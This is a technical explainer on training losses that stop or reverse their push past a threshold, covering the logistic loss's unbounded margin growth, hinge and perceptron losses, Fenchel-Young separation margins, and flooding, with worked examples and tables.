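# Hinge loss, flooding and other training losses that stop pushing past a threshold

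## Why training keeps enlarging the margin after every example is right

Threshold losses are training objectives that stop pushing a model to improve, or push it back, once its performance on the training examples reaches a chosen level. The best known is the hinge loss of the support vector machine, a classification method from the 1990s. Flooding, from 2020, is more recent. Most classifiers instead use a loss that keeps falling as the model grows more confident and never reaches a minimum.

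### Scores, margins and losses

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail. With two classes, the model computes a score for each input and predicts the class from the score's sign. If the correct label is written as +1 or −1, the margin is the label times the score. If a spam message (label +1) and an ordinary message (label −1) both score 3, their margins are 3 and −3, and the model has misclassified the ordinary message. With more than two classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others.

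Training error is the share of training examples that the model classifies wrongly. It is hard to minimize directly, because a small change to the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) usually changes no predictions. Training instead lowers a smooth quantity called the training loss. For two classes, this is usually the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin and log is the natural logarithm. Cross-entropy extends it to many classes. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

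Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) stress in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* that zero training error and zero training loss differ. The logistic loss at a margin of exactly zero is log 2, about 0.69. Once the losses of all the examples add up to less than that, no example can be on the wrong side, so the training error must be zero. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, start their analysis of later training from this value, when the loss can still fall a long way toward zero.

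### A loss with no lowest point

The slope of the logistic loss at margin z is −1/(1 + e^z). This is −0.5 at a margin of 0, about −0.0067 at a margin of 5 and about −0.000045 at a margin of 10. Its magnitude shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so even a correctly classified example always adds some push towards a larger margin.

The smallest possible case shows where this leads. Take a model with one weight w, whose score is w times the input, and one training example with input 1 and label +1. The margin is then simply w. Start at w = 0 and use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weight changes at the rate

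dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w).

Rearranging gives (1 + e^w) dw = dt, and integrating from w = 0 at t = 0 gives

w + e^w = t + 1.

| Training time t | Weight (and margin) w | Loss | Probability the model gives the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |

The prediction is correct immediately after training starts, and further training only enlarges the margin. For large t, the term e^w dominates the left-hand side, so w is close to log t. The margin therefore grows without limit but very slowly, and each thousandfold increase in training time adds about 6.9 to w.

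### What happens with many weights

When a model has more than one weight, training can change the direction of the weights as well as their size. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction, because doubling all the weights doubles every score without changing its sign. The raw margin is therefore a poor way to compare two models. The normalised margin corrects for this by dividing the smallest margin in the training set by the size of the weights. Some neural networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the score by c^L, where L is the network's degree. For these networks, the divisor is the size of the weights raised to the power L. The direction with the largest normalised margin is called the max-margin direction.

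Data are separable if some setting of the model classifies them without error. For a linear model on separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights, because adding a small multiple of any weights that separate the data always lowers it. The addition raises the margin of every example and so lowers every term of the loss. Gradient descent with small enough steps still drives the gradient towards zero, which can happen only if the weights grow without limit.

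Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go. Their theorem covers linear models, separable data, a fixed and sufficiently small step size, and any smooth decreasing loss whose slope dies away exponentially, as that of the logistic loss does. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = v log t + r(t),

where v is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This vector points in the max-margin direction. The remainder r(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost all data sets it stays bounded, so its share of the total shrinks to nothing. The starting point makes no difference to the final direction. In the one-weight example v is 1, and the theorem gives back w ≈ log t.

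Gradient descent finds a large normalised margin, even though that isn't an explicit objective, because the examples closest to the boundary increasingly dominate the gradient. When an example's margin z is large, it contributes roughly e^(−z) to the gradient. If two examples have margins of 5 and 6, the closer one contributes about 2.7 times as much. If the weights then grow fourfold in the same direction, the margins become 20 and 24, and the closer example contributes about 55 times as much. Eventually only the closest examples matter, and their combined gradient turns the boundary until it is as far from them as possible.

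The weights turn much more slowly than the loss falls. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the gap between the normalised margin and the best possible one shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. At these rates, between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls a thousandfold and the gap roughly halves.

Lyu and Li proved that in homogeneous deep networks, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls once the training loss is low enough. They also proved that any direction the weights settle on meets the first-order conditions for maximising the margin, though it may not give the largest possible margin. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended these results to a broad class of networks with residual connections and other activation functions. The extension assumes the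 exponential loss e^(−z) and a low enough starting loss, and it does not cover networks with normalisation layers or softmax attention, which the standard transformer uses.

Which margin grows depends on the optimiser. On a small data set, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, did not reach the same direction as gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) cites later proofs that other methods, including the newer optimiser Muon, maximise margins on linear models that are defined by different measures of the size of the weights.

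### The case for training on

Soudry and colleagues argue that this growth can be useful. Predictions on new data depend on the direction of the weights, which keeps improving long after the training error has reached zero. It can improve even while the loss on validation data (examples held back from training) rises.

Suppose the one-weight model is tested on a validation example with input 1 and label −1, which it is bound to get wrong. Its loss on that example is log(1 + e^w), or about 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. The loss doubles even though the model's answers stay the same. In general, if the max-margin direction misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually rises at least in proportion to log t, whatever happens to the validation error. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise using the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when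 to stop training.

They illustrate the point with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training error was zero, the validation loss rose from 1.01 to 1.18, and the validation error fell from 8.92% to 8.9%. This is weak evidence that longer training helps. A change of 0.02 percentage points in a single run could easily be chance, and the larger improvement, from 9.1% at epoch 400 to 8.92% at epoch 2,000, began before the training error had quite reached zero. The run does show that validation loss can rise by a sixth without reducing accuracy.

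Lyu and Li give a second reason to keep training. With a larger normalised margin, an input must change more before the prediction flips, and in their image experiments longer training made networks noticeably more robust to such changes. They also sped up training by increasing the step size as the loss fell. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this took the training loss below 10^(−800), and the normalised margin grew much faster than with a constant step size.

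However, much of the late training does not improve the direction of the weights. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the updates lined up closely with the direction that only scales up the scores. In the output layers, the cosine similarity reached 0.9, where 1 is perfect alignment. When Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each update that lay along the existing weights, the networks performed well on unseen examples sooner. These tasks are unusual because networks memorise the training set long before they learn the rule, but the result separates two effects that ordinary training combines. These are the change in direction, which can help, and the growth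 in scale, which here delayed good performance on unseen examples.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats a large margin as an important clue to why models get good test results, but not a full explanation. Ishida and colleagues disagree with Soudry and colleagues and argue that the continued fall in training loss makes models overconfident and worsens their test performance.

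### What ends the growth on a real computer

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Standard code for cross-entropy adds e^(−z) to 1. Once the margin z is large enough, the sum rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient on the correct class's score becomes exactly zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts this threshold at a margin of about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. The one-weight model would reach the first of these margins at about t = 250 and the second at about t = 16 million.

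Rounding is a poor threshold, however, because the gradients on the wrong classes' scores do not round to zero at the same point as the gradient on the correct class's score. Training therefore keeps pushing the wrong scores down after it has stopped pushing the correct one up. Barron and colleagues trace sudden spikes in the training loss under Adam-type optimisers to this mismatch. Their corrected code removes the rounding error, and the margin then grows past the old limit.

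Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, limits the margin more predictably. Barron and colleagues combined it with their corrected code and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay built in. The margin levelled off near log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant that AdamW adds to avoid dividing by zero. At the usual ε of 10^(−8), log(1/ε) is 18.4 and the measured margin was 17.9; at 10^(−12), the values were 27.6 and 27.4. Without weight decay, the margin kept rising. They add that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

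The loss still has a slope even at such a plateau, but weight decay balances it. The level where this happens depends on the optimiser's settings, and few users will have chosen it deliberately.

### Two ways for a loss to stop

A threshold loss builds the stopping point into the loss itself. Outside machine learning, the idea behind it is called satisficing, which means accepting any option that meets a set standard, without preferring those that exceed it.

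One way to build such a loss is to make its gradient exactly zero beyond some margin. In *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses*, Bao, Sakaue and Takezawa (2025) define a loss's separation margin as the smallest positive margin at and beyond which the loss is exactly zero. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), has a separation margin of 1, while the logistic loss has none.

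The other way is to let the gradient reverse. Flooding does this by switching from descent to ascent whenever the training loss drops below a chosen positive level. With squared loss, the gradient also reverses once a score passes its target. If the target is 1, a score of 3 gives the same loss as a score of −1, so, as Prieto and colleagues point out, larger scores can overshoot and raise the loss.

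A model that is already past the threshold stays where it is if the gradient vanishes there, but returns to the threshold if the gradient reverses. For example, if the one-weight model starts at w = 5, the hinge loss leaves it at 5, while the squared loss with a target of 1 brings it back to 1.

A threshold can apply to the loss of each example, the average loss of each batch (the small random group of examples used in one training step) or the average loss over the whole data set. Suppose training raises the loss when it is below 0.10 and lowers it when it is above, and two examples have losses of 0.01 and 0.19. If the threshold applies to each example, training raises the first loss and lowers the second. If it applies to their average, which is exactly 0.10, training leaves both alone, and the first example can keep its very large margin as long as the second example's loss is high enough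 to keep the average at 0.10. Ishida and colleagues define flooding on the average over the whole training set but in practice apply it to each batch, so whether a step raises or lowers the loss depends partly on which examples happen to be in the batch.

When a loss applies its threshold to each example separately, an example's margin can still grow or shrink after its own gradient has vanished, because training on the other examples changes the weights they all share.

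## Choosing a loss that goes flat: the hinge family

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), falls in a straight line until the margin z reaches 1, then stays at zero. An example with a margin of −2 has a loss of 3, and one with a margin of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6. Support vector machines made this loss popular, but classifiers that learn only from examples below a threshold date back to the 1950s.

### Which examples still move the weights

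For a linear model, the gradient of the hinge loss on an example with input x and label y is −yx when the margin is below 1 and zero when it is above 1. A step of gradient descent adds a multiple of yx to the weights for each example below the threshold and adds nothing for the others. Correctly classified examples still contribute if their margins are between 0 and 1. Below the threshold, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is always −1, whether the example is badly misclassified or almost at the threshold.

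At a margin of exactly 1, the loss has a corner and therefore no gradient. Gradient descent uses a subgradient there, which is the slope of any straight line that touches the loss at that point and never rises above it. Any slope from −1 to 0 qualifies. The usual choice is 0, as in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), so an example that has just reached the threshold no longer moves the weights.

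In the one-weight model from the previous section, gradient flow on the hinge loss raises w at a constant rate of 1 until it reaches w = 1 at t = 1, and w stays there. Under the logistic loss, w has reached only 0.44 by then. The hinge loss also works when z is the difference between two scores, as when a model learns which of two answers people prefer.

### From the perceptron to the support vector machine

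The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958, goes through the training examples one at a time. If it misclassifies an example, it adds yx to the weights; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. This amounts to gradient descent with a step size of 1 on the loss max(0, −z), which goes flat at a margin of 0.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short proof of Novikoff's 1962 theorem that the perceptron stops on separable data. Suppose that every input has length at most r, and that some boundary separates the classes with every example at least a distance ρ away from it. Starting from zero weights, the perceptron then makes at most r²/ρ² updates. The proof tracks two quantities over M updates:

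- The component of the weights along the separating direction grows by at least ρ with each update, so it is at least Mρ.
- The squared length of the weights grows by at most r² with each update, because the perceptron only adds a vector yx that doesn't already point the same way as the weights. The length is therefore at most r√M.

A component can't be longer than the whole vector, so Mρ ≤ r√M, which gives M ≤ r²/ρ². If r = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 updates, however many examples or weights there are.

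*Patterns, predictions, and actions* extends this argument to a perceptron that updates whenever the margin is below 1. This version is gradient descent on the hinge loss, with a step size of 1 and one randomly chosen example per step. It can update on an example that the weights already classify correctly, so each update can add as much as r² + 2 to the squared length of the weight vector. The bound on the number of updates becomes (r² + 2)/ρ², which is 300 in the same case.

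These inequalities also give a lower bound on the normalised margin when the updates end. At that point, every margin is at least 1 and the length of the weights is at most (r² + 2)/ρ, so the normalised margin is at least ρ/(r² + 2). With r = 1, this bound is a third of the best possible normalised margin. With a step size of η, the bound becomes ρ/(ηr² + 2), so very small steps raise it to almost half of the best possible.

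A flat region also helps explain why the classifier works on new data. If an example never triggers an update, removing it from the training set leaves the final weights unchanged. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* uses this property to bound the chance that a new example from the same source has a margin below 1, and credits the argument to Vapnik and Chervonenkis. With n training examples, that chance is at most the expected value of (r² + 2)/ρ², divided by n + 1. For 10,000 examples with r = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 3%.

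If the data are not separable, the perceptron keeps making updates for as long as it cycles through them. Mohri and Rostamizadeh show that it still makes at most (r/ρ + √H)² updates. Here H is the hinge loss of any classifier with weights of length 1, summed over the examples that triggered updates, with the threshold at ρ instead of 1. If r = 1, ρ = 0.1 and H = 25, the perceptron makes at most 225 updates.

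The perceptron accepts the first weights that meet its threshold. For separable data, the support vector machine instead finds the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Molitor, Needell and Ward (2019), in *Bias of Homotopic Gradient Descent for the Hinge Loss*, explain that this is the shortest weight vector with zero hinge loss and that it also has the largest normalised margin. The same vector v sets the final direction under the logistic loss in the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the support vector machine to data that no boundary separates without errors.

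The hinge loss alone does not select this vector. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that without a penalty on large weights, a required margin of 1 has no real effect, because any separating weights can be scaled up until they satisfy it. A support vector machine therefore combines the hinge loss with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which is a form of weight decay.

### Passive-aggressive updates

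The perceptron's steps have a fixed size, so a single update may fall short of the threshold or go far past it. Shalev-Shwartz, Crammer and colleagues (2003), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, and Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006), in a longer paper of the same title, instead choose each update by solving a small optimisation problem. In the basic version, the algorithm leaves the weights alone if the current example has a margin of at least 1. Otherwise it moves to the nearest weights that give the example a margin of exactly 1:

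new w = w + (hinge loss / ‖x‖²) yx,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input.

For example, suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the next example has input (1, 0) and label +1. Its margin is 0.5 and its hinge loss is 0.5, so the update moves the weights to (1, 0.5). If the same example comes up again straight away, the weights stay the same.

The update enforces the threshold only for the current example, and it can push others below their thresholds or far above them. It also meets the threshold exactly even when the example is mislabelled. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove worst-case bounds on the total loss, both for data on which some fixed weights meet every threshold and for data on which none do.

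### How abruptly the push ends

The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z)², also reaches zero at a margin of 1, but its slope shrinks gradually to zero as the margin approaches 1. The modified Huber loss has the same shape near the threshold but limits the slope for bad mistakes. Bao and colleagues use a version that equals max(0, 1 − z)²/4 for margins of −1 or more and −z for lower margins. The table compares the slopes of these losses with that of the logistic loss.

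| Margin z | Hinge | Squared hinge | Modified Huber | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −8 | −1 | −0.95 |
| 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |

The squared hinge gives a badly misclassified example much more influence than the other losses do, which is risky if its label is wrong. The hinge and modified Huber losses limit that influence.

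A gradient that fades gradually also changes how training ends. Under gradient flow, the one-weight model follows w = 1 − e^(−2t) with the squared hinge and w = 1 − e^(−t/2) with the modified Huber loss, so in both cases w approaches 1 without reaching it. With gradient descent on the squared hinge and a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap. With a step size of 0.6, the first step takes w from 0 to 1.2, where training stops because the gradient is exactly zero. The weight stays bounded either way, but the gradient reaches exactly zero only if a step jumps past the threshold.

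### A loss with no flat region at all

Removing the max from the hinge loss leaves 1 − z, which van Rooyen and colleagues proposed in 2015 as the "unhinged" loss. Its slope is −1 at every margin. Long and Servedio (2021) show in *The perils of being unhinged* that a linear model trained on this loss has the same gradient at every step, so its weights, starting from zero, move in a straight line in the direction of the sum of all the vectors yx. The weights grow in proportion to the number of steps, much faster than the logarithmic growth under the logistic loss.

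The unhinged loss is attractive because it resists label noise. If each label flips at random with probability p < 1/2, the expected gradient is multiplied by 1 − 2p but keeps its direction. With a fifth of the labels wrong, training is therefore 40% slower. Many other losses lack this protection. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that for any loss in a class that includes the logistic, and any noise rate below one half, there is a separable data set of three points on which minimising the loss with noisy labels gives a classifier that is wrong half the time.

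However, the unhinged loss can fail just as badly with perfect labels. Long and Servedio construct a case with three points, each multiplied by its label so that a positive score is correct. In one instance, a quarter of the data is at (1, 0), a quarter is close to (0.05, 1) and half is at (0.05, −0.1). The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly, but the unhinged loss leads to weights in the direction (0.29, 0.20), which give the third point a negative score and so misclassify half the data.

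The first two points cause this failure because they keep influencing the weights long after the model has classified them correctly. Under the hinge loss, they would stop doing so at a margin of 1, and the third point could then turn the boundary. Long and Servedio add that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, so the construction shows a possible failure rather than a typical one.

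### The stopping point depends on the path

A disadvantage of dropping out early is that training can end before the weights point in a good direction. An example uses the label-signed points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 5), a data set from *Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss* (Lizama, 2020). The best direction is (1, 1), with a normalised margin of 0.707. In this example, a linear model is trained with the hinge loss and no weight decay, starting from w = 0 and summing the gradients of all three points at each step.

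At the start all three margins are zero, so the first step moves the weights along the sum, (11, 6). With a step size of 0.1, this gives w = (1.1, 0.6) and margins of 1.1, 0.6 and 14. Only the second point is still below the threshold, so each further step adds 0.1 to the second weight. After five steps in total, training stops at (1.1, 1.0), where the normalised margin is 0.673.

With a step size of 0.3, the first step reaches (3.3, 1.8). All three margins are now above 1, so training stops there, at a normalised margin of 0.479. The distant point (10, 5) contributed most of that step, although it does not affect the best boundary. Training with the unhinged loss would keep the same direction, and so the same normalised margin, however long it continued.

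| Starting weights | Step size | Steps taken | Final weights | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.05 | 15 | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.707 |
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 5 | (1.1, 1.0) | 0.673 |
| (0, 0) | 0.3 | 1 | (3.3, 1.8) | 0.479 |
| (3, 0) | 0.1 | 10 | (3.0, 1.0) | 0.316 |

All four runs end with zero training error and zero hinge loss, so the loss can't distinguish between them. The loss is also zero at (1, 100), where the normalised margin is only 0.01. The convention at the corner also affects where a run ends. If a program treats a margin of exactly 1 as too small, the second run takes one more step, to (1.1, 1.1), and reaches the best direction.

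Small steps from zero find the best direction here, but they don't always. With the two label-signed points (1, 0) and (1, 1), the best direction is (1, 0), with a normalised margin of 1. Gradient flow on the hinge loss first moves the weights along (2, 1) to (2/3, 1/3), where the second point reaches its threshold. After that, only the first point contributes to the gradient, and training ends at (1, 1/3), with a normalised margin of 0.949. Passive-aggressive updates end at (1, 0) if they start with the first point, and at (1, 0.5) if they start with the second.

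The logistic loss has no such dependence in the long run, but the theorem of Soudry and colleagues does not cover the hinge because it requires a smooth loss that never stops falling. Lizama's remedy is a modified hinge that starts pushing again each time every example has met the threshold, so it no longer stops permanently.

### A test for whether a loss goes flat

The hinge, squared hinge and modified Huber losses all have a separation margin of 1. For less familiar losses, the flat region may not be obvious from the formula. Bao and colleagues use a simple test for Fenchel-Young losses, a broad family that includes the logistic and modified Huber losses.

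With two classes, each loss in the family comes from a convex function φ(μ), its potential, where μ is a probability between 0 and 1. The loss at margin z is the largest value that

−zμ − φ(μ)

takes over all μ. The maximising μ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, and it also equals the size of the loss's slope. The potential is zero at μ = 0 and μ = 1 and negative in between, so the term −φ(μ) favours uncertainty. The term −zμ counts against uncertainty when the margin is positive.

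The loss is exactly zero when the best choice is μ = 0. As μ rises from zero, the expression initially changes at the rate −z − φ′(0), where φ′(0) is the slope of the potential at zero. If this rate is zero or negative, no other μ does better, because φ is convex. The loss is therefore zero for every margin z of at least −φ′(0). This threshold is called the separation margin, and a loss has one if its potential has a finite slope at the ends of the interval.

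The potential of the logistic loss is μ log μ + (1 − μ) log(1 − μ). Its slope, log(μ/(1 − μ)), falls without limit as μ approaches zero, so the logistic loss never goes flat. The modified Huber loss has the potential μ² − μ, whose slope at zero is −1, so its separation margin is 1. The hinge loss has the potential −μ, which has the same slope at zero and so gives the same margin, although it does not meet Bao and colleagues' usual requirement that a potential treat the two labels symmetrically. The hinge's μ jumps from 1 to 0 at the threshold, so it is useless as a probability.

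The Tsallis losses connect these cases. Their potential is

φ(μ) = (μ^q + (1 − μ)^q − 1)/(q − 1),

and for q above 1 their separation margin is q/(q − 1). At q = 2 the loss is a rescaled modified Huber loss that goes flat at a margin of 2. The separation margin is 3 at q = 1.5 and 11 at q = 1.1. As q approaches 1, the loss turns into the logistic loss and the threshold moves off to infinity. The Rényi losses use a different potential, log(μ^q + (1 − μ)^q)/(q − 1), and have the same separation margins for q between 1 and 2.

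### Convergence at any step size

Standard theory guarantees that gradient descent lowers a smooth loss if the steps are small enough, but neural networks often train with larger steps. Bao and colleagues asked which losses allow convergence at any fixed step size. They studied linear classifiers on separable data, with inputs of length at most 1 and every example at least ρ from the best boundary. Training started from zero weights and used the average loss over all n examples at every step.

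The proof adapts the perceptron argument. As long as the average loss is above a target ε, at least one example has a slope steeper than some minimum that depends on ε. Each step therefore adds at least a fixed amount to the component of the weights along the best direction. A loss with separation margin m also keeps the weights from growing indefinitely. If its slope is never steeper than −1, their length stays below (4m + η)/ρ for a step size of η. The growing component would eventually exceed this limit, so the loss must fall to ε first.

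The number of steps in the resulting guarantee grows as ε^(−α), where α depends on how the slope fades as the loss approaches zero. For the logistic loss, the slope is almost equal to the loss, and α is 1. For the Tsallis loss with q = 2, the slope is proportional to the square root of the loss, so it stays fairly large even when the loss is small. For the Rényi loss with q = 2, the slope is proportional to the cube root of the loss. At a margin of 1.98, just below the threshold of 2 that the Tsallis and Rényi losses share, their slopes are −0.005 and about −0.066, respectively.

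| Loss | Separation margin | Growth in the number of steps | Increase for a loss 1,000 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | none | ε^(−1), times logarithmic factors | about 1,000-fold |
| Tsallis, q = 1.5 | 3 | ε^(−2/3) | 100-fold |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | 2 | ε^(−1/2) | 32-fold |
| Rényi, q = 2 | 2 | ε^(−1/3) | 10-fold |

These bounds are worst-case guarantees and predict actual training times poorly. For the Rényi loss with 100 examples, ρ = 0.1, a step size of 1 and a target loss of 0.001, the bound is about 5.8 million steps. The theorem requires a strictly convex potential, so it doesn't cover the hinge loss, but the older perceptron argument shows that training with the hinge loss stops.

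Bao and colleagues attribute the better rates to the separation margin. But the logistic loss can be much faster with other step sizes, so this is not a general advantage over it. They cite a result by Wu and colleagues in which the logistic loss matches the ε^(−1/2) rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when the step size is proportional to the planned number of steps. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that the logistic loss falls almost exponentially if the step size adapts during training. *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) shows that, with large enough steps, the number of steps need not grow at all as the target loss shrinks. With very large steps, the scores become so large that most examples have a slope close to 0 or −1, much as in the perceptron.

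The limit on the weights is a more lasting difference. In a small experiment with four data points, Bao and colleagues found that the weights kept growing under the logistic loss but levelled off under the Tsallis loss with q = 2. With large enough steps, the Tsallis losses with q = 1.5 and q = 2 also reached exactly zero after finitely many steps. They have not proved that this always happens, and they suspect a proof would need further assumptions about the data.

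They also leave open whether losses with a separation margin move the weights towards the max-margin direction, as the logistic loss does. The weights do not always reach that direction exactly. On the two points (1, 0) and (1, 1), for example, training with the modified Huber loss and very small steps from zero brings the weights to roughly (1, 0.27), where the normalised margin is 0.96 and the best possible is 1. No theorem yet bounds this shortfall for the smoother losses in the family, or shows how it depends on the step size.

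## Choosing a loss that turns back: flooding and its variants

Unlike the hinge loss, flooding also pulls back a model that is already past the threshold. It works with almost any existing loss because it only changes the sign of the gradient.

### Descent above the level, ascent below it

Let J be the ordinary training loss and b the flood level, a positive number that the user chooses. Ishida and colleagues replace J with

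|J − b| + b.

When J is above b, this expression equals J, and training proceeds by gradient descent as usual. When J is below b, it equals 2b − J, so lowering it raises J, and training switches to gradient ascent on J. The "+ b" doesn't affect the gradient and only keeps the reported value equal to J when J is above b. In PyTorch, the change takes one line, `(loss - b).abs() + b`, placed just before the gradient is computed.

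Under plain gradient descent, flooding can reverse a step but doesn't change its length. The steps therefore don't shrink as the loss nears the flood level, and the loss usually keeps crossing it instead of settling there.

In the one-weight model with the logistic loss, a flood level of 0.05 corresponds to a margin of 2.97, which training reaches at about t = 21. Flooding then holds the margin near that value.

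A flooded model can still classify every training example correctly, since a loss of 0.05 on each one means a probability of about 0.95 for each correct label. Ishida and colleagues contrast flooding with weight decay and early stopping, which also keep the loss above zero, but indirectly. Flooding lets the user set the level of the loss directly, although finding a good value still takes some searching.

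### An earlier version for losses that went negative

Gradient ascent had already served a similar purpose in a setting where the training loss could fall below zero. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, trained classifiers on positive examples and unlabelled ones, without any examples known to be negative. They needed to estimate how much the negative examples contribute to the total loss. The standard estimate treats every unlabelled example as negative and then subtracts the part due to the positives hidden among them:

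r = (average loss of labelling the unlabelled examples negative) − π × (average loss of labelling the known positives negative),

where π is the share of positives in the population. The true contribution can't be negative, but r can. A flexible network can memorise the known positives and give them very high scores, which makes the subtracted term large. If π is 0.5 and the two averages are 0.1 and 5, r is −2.4. With an unbounded loss such as the logistic, training can keep lowering r indefinitely.

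Kiryo and colleagues replaced r with max(0, r), which has a flat region like that of the hinge loss. If r falls below a small tolerance on a batch, their training algorithm goes further and takes a step that raises r, to undo part of the overfitting to that batch. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on this correction.

Ishida and colleagues cite this work as a forerunner but point out that their motivation differs. A negative r must be wrong, which is a clear reason to correct it. An ordinary training loss can be 0.01, however, and raising it to 0.05 makes sense only if such a low loss does harm.

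### What happens around the flood level

*Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding* (Holland and Nakatani, 2023) illustrates flooding with the loss f(x) = x²/2, a starting point of x = −2, a step size of 0.1 and a flood level of 0.5. The loss equals the flood level at x = −1 and x = 1. The slope of f at x is x, so a descent step multiplies x by 0.9 and an ascent step multiplies it by 1.1.

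| Step | x | Loss | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.000 | 2.000 | descent |
| 6 | −1.063 | 0.565 | descent |
| 7 | −0.957 | 0.458 | ascent |
| 8 | −1.052 | 0.554 | descent |
| 9 | −0.947 | 0.448 | ascent |
| 10 | −1.042 | 0.543 | descent |

Each descent step is slightly longer than the ascent step before it, because the slope is steeper at the higher point. Each pair of steps multiplies x by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which moves it 1% closer to zero.

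This drift can't continue for long. At step 20, an ascent step reaches only −0.991, where the loss is still below 0.5, so flooding ascends again, to −1.090, and the drift starts over. The drift is limited here because there is only one weight, and holding the loss near 0.5 also holds x near −1. When a model has many weights, a surface of settings has the same loss, and the model can drift along that surface.

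### How two steps lower the gradient

Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, showed what this drift does in general. Suppose the loss is below the flood level at weights θ, and one ascent step of size η takes it above the level. The new weights are θ + η∇J(θ), where ∇J is the gradient. The next step is a descent step from there, so after both steps the weights are

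θ − η[∇J(θ + η∇J(θ)) − ∇J(θ)].

The bracketed term is the change in the gradient over a short move uphill. For small η, it is approximately ηH∇J(θ), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Since H∇J is the gradient of ½‖∇J‖², the two steps together are approximately one descent step of size η² on half the squared length of the gradient. For f(x) = x²/2, half the squared gradient is also x²/2, and a descent step of size 0.1² = 0.01 on it multiplies x by 0.99, as in the table. The approximation is exact for any quadratic loss.

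If the pair starts above the level instead, the descent step comes first, and the result is

θ − η[∇J(θ) − ∇J(θ − η∇J(θ))],

which has the same approximation for small η.

The identity holds only when one step carries the loss across the flood level and the next step goes the other way. It doesn't apply early in training, when the loss is far above the level, or whenever flooding takes two ascent steps in a row. It also assumes plain gradient descent with a fixed step size on the full training set, so it describes training less accurately with small batches or optimisers such as Adam.

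A smaller gradient at the same loss usually means a flatter region. In a valley whose floor has zero loss and whose walls have curvature h, a point at distance s from the floor has loss hs²/2 and a gradient of length hs, so the squared gradient is 2h times the loss. If flooding holds the loss at b, the gradient can shrink only if the model moves to a part of the valley where h is smaller. In ordinary training, the loss and the gradient both approach zero whether the valley is steep or gentle, so a small gradient can't be used to tell the two apart.

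A loss with two weights, J = (x² + 4y²)/2, shows the effect. It is four times as curved along y as along x. In this example, the flood level is 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and training starts at (0.65, 0.40).

| Step | x | y | Loss | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 2.98 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 1.90 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 1.33 |

An ascent step and a descent step together shrink y by 16% but x by only 1%. This run takes 23 ascent steps and 17 descent steps, and the extra ascent steps keep the loss from falling. The loss ends almost where it started, while the squared gradient falls by more than half. At a loss of 0.5, the smallest possible squared gradient is 1, which occurs at x = 1 or −1 and y = 0.

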